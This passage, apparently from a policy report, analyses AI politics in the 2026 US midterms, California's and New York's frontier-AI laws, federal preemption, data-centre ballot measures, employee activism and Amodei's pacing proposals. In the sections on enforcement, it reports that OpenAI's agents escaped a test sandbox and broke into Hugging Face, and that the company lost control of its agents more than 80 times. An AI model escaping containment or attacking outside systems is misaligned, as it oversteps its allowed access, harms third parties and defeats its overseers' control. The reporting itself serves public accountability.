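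In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concludes from the exit polls that data centres were a top issue for most voters. But Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last in his firm's survey, driving the vote of just 1% of respondents (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

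The figures differ so much mainly because the pollsters asked different questions. Voters asked about one issue at a time can call the economy, democracy, immigration and data centres all major factors. These answers overstate each issue's effect, because many of these people would have voted the same way without it. Voters who have to choose one issue usually choose something broader than data centres. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in 10 voters said the economy was the country's most important issue and about three in 10 said the state of democracy, which left about three in 10 for everything else.

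Polling voters on their single most important issue can understate AI's effect on elections. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may answer "the economy". A secondary issue can also decide a close race by changing one vote in a hundred.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of a preference too weak to make voters change parties. Large majorities in every Senate battleground opposed a data centre in their own community. Most opponents supported Democrats, but most Republicans were also opposed and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

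*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reaches the most plausible conclusion, which is that AI did not decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 local contests in which the issue was directly on the ballot. Voters in these contests could express a view on AI without abandoning their party.

Much of this public feeling was about buildings and jobs. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" places where nobody works, and some wondered whether the centres would be used for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in the same *Newsweek* discussion that voters were angry at a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control, not at one particular use of AI. That anger could support many kinds of regulation, but it doesn't favour any particular rule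 on how a company tests its models. Voters can also hardly punish a company or an official for military work they have never heard of.

### Does it matter that an AI company paid for the campaign?

Critics can object that the midterms pitted Anthropic against OpenAI's allies more than the public against the industry. Anthropic might want rules that it already follows and that would cost its competitors more. Politicians who owe their seats to Anthropic's allies might also hesitate to regulate Anthropic more strictly than it wants.

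The objection has some force even though Anthropic's $40 million could not be spent on elections. A nonprofit that receives money for research and lobbying can free up other donors' money for campaigns, if it has any. People at Anthropic also gave directly to the super PACs, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million to the Public First network, and some of its researchers.

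However, Anthropic did not control everyone on its side. Teachers' and professors' unions helped to fund Guardrails Alliance, and Chris Larsen, who co-founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple, funded another group allied with Public First. Some of the winning candidates want much more regulation than most developers do. Abdul El-Sayed, who beat the Republican Mike Rogers in Michigan's Senate race with the support of Guardrails Alliance, called for a new federal agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence.

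A company's motive also matters less if the rule it supports binds the company as well as its competitors. In the Armstrong model, a common minimum of safety benefits a careful developer and everyone else. Anthropic's money is more worrying where its interests and the public's diverge, for example over how long a government should be able to delay Anthropic's most profitable model. If the legislators it helped would never vote against it on such a question, the public has only replaced one industry patron with another. Those legislators have not yet had to choose, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

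An AI company is also an unreliable source of money for the public's side. Anthropic could stop giving if its commercial position or its opinion of regulation changed. The unions and small donors that fund the other groups have less money, but their support does not depend on a single company's strategy.

### What the new Congress can do

Congress can use some of its powers without the president's consent. Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and subpoena testimony and documents. The Senate can reject the president's nominees. Either house can block a law the industry wants, such as one that overrides state AI laws without setting strict standards.

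Congressional committees could use subpoenas to obtain information about some of the work kept secret from voters. They could demand the government's unpublished framework for testing models, or the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI and other suppliers. A company cannot refuse a congressional subpoena just because the answer contains trade secrets. Government officials are harder to compel, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute those who refuse. If a committee takes classified evidence in private, voters may not learn what its members heard.

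New laws are harder to pass. The day after the election, Hashim estimated that Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them to pass an AI law. If Trump vetoed it, an override would need two-thirds of each house, including 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican members of the House even if every Democrat voted in favour.

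Hashim thinks a strong law requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models is likely to pass in early 2027. He expects Republicans to be more willing to oppose Trump and companies to soften their opposition, and he thinks Trump might sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. This is possible, but it depends on Trump and the defeated Republicans concluding that they should regulate AI. If polls show that voters cared mainly about prices, Republicans could reasonably draw a different lesson. Revell (2026) stresses in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the president keeps his veto.

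Congress can discourage a veto by putting AI rules into a bill that the president needs. The annual defence bill is an obvious candidate, because it could also contain the limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance that Anthropic failed to keep in its contract. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him within days. That bill had large majorities from both parties, which a bill restricting military AI might not attract.

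The president would also influence any law that passed by choosing the head of the agency that enforced it, who could interpret the law narrowly or bring few cases. The Senate could reject a nominee who opposed the law, and Congress could demand explanations, but neither could force an unwilling regulator to take a developer to court.

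## Powers held by state and local governments

American states and towns can restrict AI without waiting for Congress. A state legislature can set rules for companies that do business in the state, and state and local governments can refuse a data centre the land, water or electricity it needs. State laws can change how a company tests and guards its models, but Congress can override them. Refusing a data centre physically obstructs a company, though residents may not know or care what the computers inside would do.

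One state's rules can affect companies across the country. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small pens, even though nearly all of those farms are in other states. A developer could avoid a state's AI law by giving up its customers there, but would be reluctant to leave California or New York. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also have their headquarters in California.

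### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law on the safety of frontier models. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

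Under SB 53, companies write their own safety frameworks and the state can fine them for violating those frameworks, but the law itself sets no safety standard. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws while the technology is changing quickly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with mandatory transparency. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California needs more outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents. Regulators and developers evidently recruit from the same small group of experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

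Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. The company initially decides what to withhold from the public, but an investigator could later check its redactions against the full text.

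New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's SB 53, but Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, finds differences that could matter to companies trying to comply with both.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended March 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
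| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

These fines are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and much less for the largest developers.

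### How both laws became weaker

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. His veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, objected that a law covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security". SB 53 also concentrates on the largest models, so that objection cannot explain why he treated the two bills differently. He was probably more willing to sign SB 53 because it demanded less.

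Legislators weakened SB 53 further before passing it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the changes to industry lobbying. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protection mainly to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer on another team who notices a danger may have to rely on older, more general laws. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from harm to more than 100 people to harm to more than 50.

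In New York, most of the weakening came after the legislature had voted. The accounting firm KPMG explains that the governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" with legislative leaders before signing a bill, and the legislature adopts them afterwards. The bill passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut the fines. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* links the earlier differences between the two bills to concern about a patchwork of rules for companies that operate nationally.

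States can also strengthen one another's rules. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to require developers with revenue above $500 million to pay for an independent annual audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California had dropped the same idea less than a year earlier. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard.

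### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. In February a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

SB 53 faced a more serious test in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Developers mostly have to report incidents that injure someone or cause a catastrophe. They also have to report models that deceive them to get around controls, except in tests designed to elicit that behaviour. A prosecutor might argue that this exception doesn't apply because OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception, but a reporting law should clearly cover such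 an obvious incident. When the law does require a report, the developer sends it to the state rather than the public.

State officials instead used older powers, such as subpoenas. Alabama's Republican attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, after several states jointly wrote to the company (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, served a subpoena in September as part of an investigation into the attack (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

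California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. He accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the state wants civil penalties and a court order changing OpenAI's business practices. Such an order could matter more than the fines available under SB 53.

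According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that a subpoena can extract facts that companies leave out of voluntary disclosures. Even so, Bonta complains that OpenAI withheld details and handed over redacted documents.

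California has further influence over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls the company, and the state's attorney general supervises charities. Bonta's office helped oversee OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and told the company that the office had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of OpenAI's products, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. The office doesn't have this influence over developers that have always been for-profit businesses.

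### The contest over preemption

Federal law can override state laws, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the freeze on 1 July, after a compromise over a shorter one had collapsed. Fewer senators supported state regulation than voted for removal. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the freeze, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost.

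Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in opposition, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. Congress left the provision out of the bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, also looked into whether it could override state AI laws. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order. Federal officials have to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a law passed by Congress. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight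 days after the order, though the threat may have added to the pressure to narrow the bill. Even after Illinois passed its law, KPMG thought it was unclear whether the administration would challenge any of the three state laws.

The most detailed attempt at a bargain was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks much like California's and would face fines of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said that state attorneys general could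 enforce the new federal standards.

In some respects the draft federal bill was stricter than the state laws it would replace. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it added audits twice a year and a daily fine that grows for as long as a company refuses to comply. But House Democrats rejected it within hours. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling".

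A Senate draft went further, both in regulating AI companies and in restricting states. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, so the negotiators will have to introduce a new bill.

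### One national rule or fifty

The best case for a national rule starts with the fact that a developer sells the same model everywhere. If California sets the rules for that model, it also sets them for people in Texas, who cannot vote in California. The federal government also has nuclear, biological and intelligence experts whom no state can match, and it can negotiate with China and bind every competitor in the American market at once. In the Armstrong model, a safety rule works best when it covers the competitor just behind the leader, and a state law might miss that company if it does little business in the state.

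Complying with many laws also costs money. When a company must report the same incident within 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another, the difference takes up lawyers' time without making anyone safer. So far this is a weak objection to state laws on frontier models, because the three laws are similar and apply mainly to companies that can easily afford lawyers. The objection would be stronger if twenty states passed conflicting rules on how to train a model.

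But Congress has a poor record of replacing the state laws it might remove. Bonta's office argues that states often hear consumers' complaints first and can respond faster. Several enforcers are also harder to capture than one. If a president appoints a regulator who brings no cases, California can still sue, as it has sued OpenAI. A state's bad rule also does less damage if other states can try something different.

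State laws also give companies a reason to want a federal one. A developer that faces three state laws and expects ten more may accept serious federal duties in return for a single rulebook. If Congress preempts the states before agreeing on those duties, it gives up the main thing it can offer companies in exchange. A national rule is worth having if it is at least as strict as the laws it replaces and lets state attorneys general enforce it. A three-year limit on preemption offers some protection, because states regain their powers if Congress does nothing, but AI can change a lot in that time.

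### What voters decided about data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that only one town voted in the industry's favour. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts 45 measures, perhaps because it uses a broader definition.

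The 40 ballot measures in which voters rejected data centers differ greatly in how much they obstruct a developer. Williams (2026), in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, mentions bans, moratoriums and other limits, and Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists several more kinds of measure.

| Measure | What it does | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
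| Ban | Keeps data centres out of the area | Build in another area |
| Moratorium | Stops new permits for a set period | Wait, or build in another area |
| Megawatt cap | Limits a data centre's electricity use | Build a smaller one |
| Zoning referendum | Allows or blocks a particular site | Choose another site |
| Voter-approval rule | Gives residents a vote on later projects | Campaign to win the vote |
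| Advisory question | Records residents' opinion | Persuade officials to ignore it |

Voters' main concerns about data centres were local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought these projects for years.

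A data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills in two ways. The local utility may build power lines for it and recover part of the cost from all its customers. The extra demand also raises the price of generating capacity across the region. In PJM, a grid that serves all or part of 13 states, the price of reserving capacity rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. The grid's independent monitor attributed more than $9 billion of the cost to data centres, including some not yet built. A town that refuses a data centre avoids the noise and the loss of land, but its residents may still pay higher regional prices if the company builds elsewhere on the same grid.

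Water is a more local problem. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, and a very large one can use several million gallons a day. Other cooling systems use much less water but usually more electricity, so a company that addresses residents' complaints about one may worsen their complaints about the other.

Olson's theory of collective action helps explain why residents succeeded where supporters of national AI rules have struggled. The harms of a data centre fall heavily on a few neighbours, while the risks of a badly tested model are spread across everyone. A family beside a proposed site may fear for the value of its house, which is reason enough to attend a meeting, and a few hundred such families can win a vote in a small town.

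### Power over AI or only over its location

Forty refusals closed off roughly one in a thousand of the more than 38,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States, and a company training a model does not need to be near its customers. But suitable sites are much scarcer than towns, because a large data centre needs a strong grid connection, which utilities can take years to provide. A developer refused late in the process can lose its place in the queue for a connection. Companies can also build abroad or generate their own electricity, but both options add costs and delays.

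Suppose a developer spreads its computing power evenly over ten sites and doubles the total every year. If one town's refusal leaves it without a tenth of its planned capacity, it falls about eight weeks behind schedule. If towns refuse half its sites, it falls a year behind.

Eight weeks could matter to a company in a close race. But a single refusal affects only the company that wanted the site, so its rivals may move ahead. Local votes would slow the whole industry only if refusals became common enough to make sites scarce for everyone. Even then, companies would keep their existing computers, and the limit on computing power would not by itself make them more careful, since they might cut safety research before they cut training.

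Residents who would accept a data centre on certain terms may have more influence than those who refuse outright. They can ask a developer to pay for new power lines, recycle water or fund local services. Terms on AI safety are much harder to obtain. The US Supreme Court requires a condition on a building permit to be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A limit on noise can meet that standard, but a demand to test a model for its ability to design weapons hardly can. SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

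A company could voluntarily accept safety terms, but a town would struggle to enforce them. Town officials may not know which company's models will run in a data center, and the owner may rent the computers to several customers. Most towns also have no one qualified to judge a safety test.

State governments are better placed to combine the two powers. Most states offer tax breaks for data centres, and Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that the state's main exemption was worth $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. A legislature could reserve such a tax break for companies that pass an independent safety audit. A developer could turn down the money, and other states competing for investment might offer better terms, but a state can attach conditions to a subsidy more freely than a town can to a building permit. The state could also employ people to check the audits.

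State regulation and local zoning have little effect on military work. States cannot regulate the armed forces' own operations, and developers can redact national-security information from the documents that SB 53 requires them to publish. Local zoning is even weaker on federal property. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, and the Air Force offered companies land on five of its bases.

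## Employees, unions and companies that ask for rules

Town councils have no authority over a data centre on an Air Force base, but the people who build the models that run there can refuse to work on them. Their employers can ask Congress for rules, as several did in 2026. Employees and companies know the technology better than any other possible counterweight, but earning their living from it limits their independence.

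### What AI employees can withhold

AI companies compete for a small number of experienced researchers. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites Haydn Belfield's finding that this shortage and a shared culture had helped AI staff to organise.

Employees also have inside knowledge. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. Without such sources, outsiders would know much less about unreleased models.

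Employees can also leave, and recruits can choose a different employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is an employer's favorable account of its own influence, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates may name a practice just to fit in.

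Resignation is a weaker form of protest if only worried employees resign, because the company keeps the people least likely to object. Trent notes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a public warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei called for a slowdown days later, but the reasons he gave were the speed of AI progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

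The most successful show of employee power so far reversed a board's decision rather than restraining a developer. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose duty was to the organisation's mission and not to investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He was back within five days. Many of those employees were about to sell shares in a deal that the crisis had put at risk.

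### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and several resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

The protesters had asked one employer, Google, for a single decision that it could afford to make. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, and Google's parent company had revenue of more than $130 billion that year. The Pentagon continued the programme because another company, Palantir, took over the work.

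Google removed its pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, citing global competition for leadership in AI. In April 2026 more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, urged Google to refuse classified military work. The next day, the company signed a deal for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But this wording is only advisory, and Google cannot see what happens on the Pentagon's classified networks.

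*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why the second protest failed. Layoffs had made staff easier to replace, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Google never clearly told staff that it was negotiating the contract. It could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms, and to what the Pentagon had done to Anthropic for refusing them.

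Staff pressure still had some effect elsewhere. Nolan reports that Altman apologised for OpenAI's "sloppy and opportunistic" Pentagon deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it after it led to internal dissent, a senior resignation and a customer boycott. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It blamed a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, so some of the caution of 2018 may have outlasted the pledge.

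### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later had 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The letter was addressed to Washington, and it puts little pressure on the company leaders who signed it.

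The letter asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast AI advances once it can automate its own research. It did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Fortune (2026) found the letter's language careful and slightly vague.

The statement's vagueness made it easier for employees of competing companies to sign the same text. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination". More than a thousand signatures make it harder for a researcher who privately favours a slower pace to assume that researchers at rival companies don't.

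| Campaign | Whom it addressed | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven petition, 2018 | Google | Leave the programme | Google left and adopted a weapons pledge, which it dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | OpenAI's board | Reinstate Altman | Altman returned within five days |
| Google staff letter, April 2026 | Google | Refuse classified work | Google signed the contract the next day |
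| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US government | Support international work on ways to pace AI | Company leaders called for a slowdown, but no law had followed by early December |

Amodei used the letter's title phrase for his September essay, so the letter probably helped set the terms of the debate. The White House has also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is a small step towards what the signatories wanted, but it is not clear that the letter caused it.

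### Whistleblower protection and its gaps

An employee who loses an argument inside a company can take the evidence to someone with power over the company. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to retaliate, but in the United States they mostly protect people who report violations of the law, such as fraud. An employee who reports that a company is training a dangerous model may not be protected, because the training may be legal.

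Companies can also discourage disclosure by contract. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox revealed them. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts.

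California's SB 53 fills part of the gap by protecting reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even when nobody has broken a law. It also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the protection applies mainly to employees who assess or manage the most serious risks, and does not cover disclosures to journalists. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers a wider range of workers and sometimes protects people who go to the press, for example when the danger is imminent.

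Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, because American law forbids public companies to punish employees who report securities fraud. An engineer who thinks Anthropic has misled investors about safety could use this law, but it would not help one who thinks the company has a reckless plan and has told investors the truth about it.

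Whistleblowing is most limited in classified work. A person with a security clearance can complain to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but may commit a crime by telling a reporter. Most of Google's engineers have no way to learn how the Pentagon uses their models, so they have nothing to report. Foreign employees take an extra risk because those on the most common American visa for skilled workers usually have 60 days after losing a job to find another employer or leave the country.

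### Automation and the value of a walkout

AI may also reduce the number of people whose refusal matters. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

This does not mean Anthropic could replace 90% of its engineers, because they increasingly direct and review the work, and a company that merged code nobody understood would soon have trouble with its product. If a hundred people now supervise work that once took a thousand, each may be harder to replace, and a walkout needs fewer participants. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from building stronger models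 to safety and security work. Amodei presents this as a loss to the company, which it would not be if AI could already do their jobs.

Human direction may become less valuable too. In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If that share keeps growing, a strike might delay a training run by days instead of stopping it. A smaller staff also means fewer potential witnesses to a secret project. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that shrinking headcounts had already made a protest like the one over Maven harder to organise.

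Employees therefore have a reason to seek lasting rules that don't depend on further walkouts, such as a statute or a right of access for outside inspectors, while companies still need their work. Management can drop a promise, such as Google's weapons pledge, once staff have less bargaining power.

### What unions outside the AI companies have won

Most unions that bargain over AI bargain with companies that use it. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won the best-known agreement after a 148-day strike in 2023. Under that contract, AI cannot count as a writer, so a studio cannot use an AI-written draft to reduce a human writer's credit or pay. A studio cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them if any material it gives them came from AI. The two sides did not agree on whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, and the guild reserved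 the right to argue that this is not allowed.

Other unions have since secured similar terms. In 2025 video-game performers ended a strike of almost eleven months with a contract that requires their consent for digital replicas of their voices or bodies and lets them suspend that consent during a future strike. Workers at ZeniMax, a game publisher owned by Microsoft, won the right to be notified when AI might affect their jobs.

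A union contract, unlike a company's voluntary principles, usually lets workers take a dispute to an arbitrator whose decision binds the employer. Journalists at Politico did this, and in 2025 an arbitrator found that the company had broken the AI terms of their contract when it introduced AI-written news summaries and a tool that generated reports for subscribers.

These agreements show that a group able to stop an employer's production can impose binding limits on AI without a disaster happening first. But the limits cover jobs, pay and consent. Even the ZeniMax contract governs how managers use AI on their staff, not how Microsoft trains its models.

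American law requires employers to bargain with unions over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over what they sell or to whom. A union at a frontier developer could therefore negotiate protection for engineers who refuse military assignments more easily than it could make the company cancel a military contract. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join a union, partly because of the company's defence work.

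### Why a developer might ask for regulation

A developer that fears both an accident and its competitors has an honest reason to want a law. If it slows down alone, it may lose customers and researchers to a less careful company, but a rule that applies to every company removes that risk. *Pacing the Frontier* used this reasoning, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem among the companies' leaders.

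A rule can also burden a company's competitors more than the company itself. Suppose testing and paperwork cost every developer $100 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $500 million. The larger company might support the rule even if it didn't improve safety.

The two motives can coexist. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Smaller competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. The law probably helped Philip Morris against its rivals, but it also restrained the company by banning most flavoured cigarettes and letting officials set standards for what a cigarette contains.

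*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that a company's support for a rule is not enough to prove capture. Critics must also show that the rule serves the industry at the public's expense and that it does so because of the industry's efforts.

### Amodei's proposals

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that as AI played a larger role in building its successors, it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. An extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities, he argued, could greatly reduce the danger. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him the same day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

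The voluntary White House accord followed, but Congress did not act. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October, lawmakers had begun to see the industry's leaders as a political liability.

Amodei's November essay outlined a law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
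2. Government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A much stronger model could not help to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

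Unlike most rules that states have passed, several of these would apply before a product reached the public. They would therefore cover some of the work that companies keep secret from voters and customers.

Other leaders made related appeals on the day the essay appeared. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister for a global pact to keep people in control. The companies wanted rules but had not agreed on a bill.

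### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from vast amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

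Forecasters expect the delay to have a much smaller effect on AI as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time.

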